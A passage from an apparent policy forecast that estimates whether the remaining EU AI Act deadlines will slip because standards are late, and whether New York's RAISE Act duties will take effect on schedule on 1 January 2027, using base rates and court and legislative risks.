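The missing standards will probably arrive well after the dates officials give. The first one appeared 14 months after its revised deadline. If the standards bodies promised the rest for June 2027 and were 14 months late again, companies would get them in August 2028, eight months after the rules began. The Commission gave late standards as a reason for the last delay to the rules and could do so again. But legislators chose fixed dates so that companies could plan, and a second postponement would annoy companies that had already paid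 for compliance.

The stages together imply a 66% chance that the date holds. Replacement dates have a poor record, and moving the estimate part of the way toward that record lowers it to 60%. The adjustment is made only once because the 45% already reflects some pessimism about standards. Both that choice and the size of the adjustment are judgments.

Crowd forecasting sites have asked mostly about the Act's passage rather than its application, so there is little to compare this forecast with. The forecast depends heavily on the chance of a proposal. If that chance is 10%, the risk of a change is about 8%, and if it is 90%, the risk is 68%. A commissioner saying publicly that late standards might justify more time would raise the chance of a proposal a long way toward 90%, since Virkkunen's remark of June 2025 came five months before the first proposal. Publication of most of the remaining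 standards by the summer would lower it.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act question resolves Yes if the duties in the current text take effect on 1 January 2027. It resolves No if, by that day, the legislature has changed them, a court has blocked them for any developer, or the state has formally suspended them. A statement about enforcement priorities, like the Colorado attorney general's, would not count as a suspension.

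The statute is the best record of when a law takes effect. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), last revised on 3 April 2026, gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendment that set this date, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. Commentary can be out of date, as with Palfreyman's (2026) *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, which advised companies two months before the signing to prepare for a 2026 start.

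New York's law starts in 26 days, so the useful comparison is with laws that had no change agreed about a month before their start. Eight of nine such dates took effect on schedule: those of the GDPR, the DMA, the DSA, MiCA, California's SB 53 and the Illinois employment law, and the AI Act's first two. Adding an imaginary success and failure gives 82%. The exception was the TikTok deadline, which failed because the official responsible for enforcing the law refused to, whereas New York's officials are hurrying to enforce theirs. Every AI law whose date moved had a replacement agreed more than a month ahead.

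The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Official dates usually warrant some skepticism, but the state has committed resources to these steps, which justifies a forecast above 82%.

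Four things could still go wrong, and each estimate is a judgment:

- The legislature doesn't change the Act in December (99%). Its next regular session opens on 6 January.
- No federal law overrides it by 1 January (99.5%). Republicans were again circulating pre-emption language a year ago, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported, and it failed.
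- The state doesn't suspend it (99%).
- No court blocks it (97%).

Multiplied together, these probabilities give 95%. The court is the largest risk because it can act within the time left. In Colorado, a judge blocked enforcement within a month of xAI's lawsuit. The Justice Department's task force on state AI laws could also sue, but as of mid-2026 it had not yet done so, according to the State of AI Report. States kept passing AI laws regardless, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported. A suit with a hearing set before New Year would justify cutting the court figure to 70%, which would lower the whole forecast to 68%.

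Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* asked about an earlier stage, whether the RAISE Act would become law before 7 February 2026. The crowd's forecast rose from 31% to 59% in a day. Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, so the two forecasts score 0.47 and 0.17. The crowd was evidently following the news closely, which is reasonable when one person decides, but a company that looked a day earlier would have seen a very different forecast.

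The 95% is only the chance that the duties start on time. In late October the Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced a RAISE Act 2.0 with Assemblymember Jordan Wright. It would require state-licensed examiners to check developers' safety practices and let the state limit the computing power they use for training, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. If the bill has a 20% chance of becoming law in 2027, and courts have a 10% chance of blocking part of the original Act after it starts, the chance that the duties start on time and are still unchanged at the end of 2027 is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 68%. That is a better basis than the 95% for a company's full-year budget.
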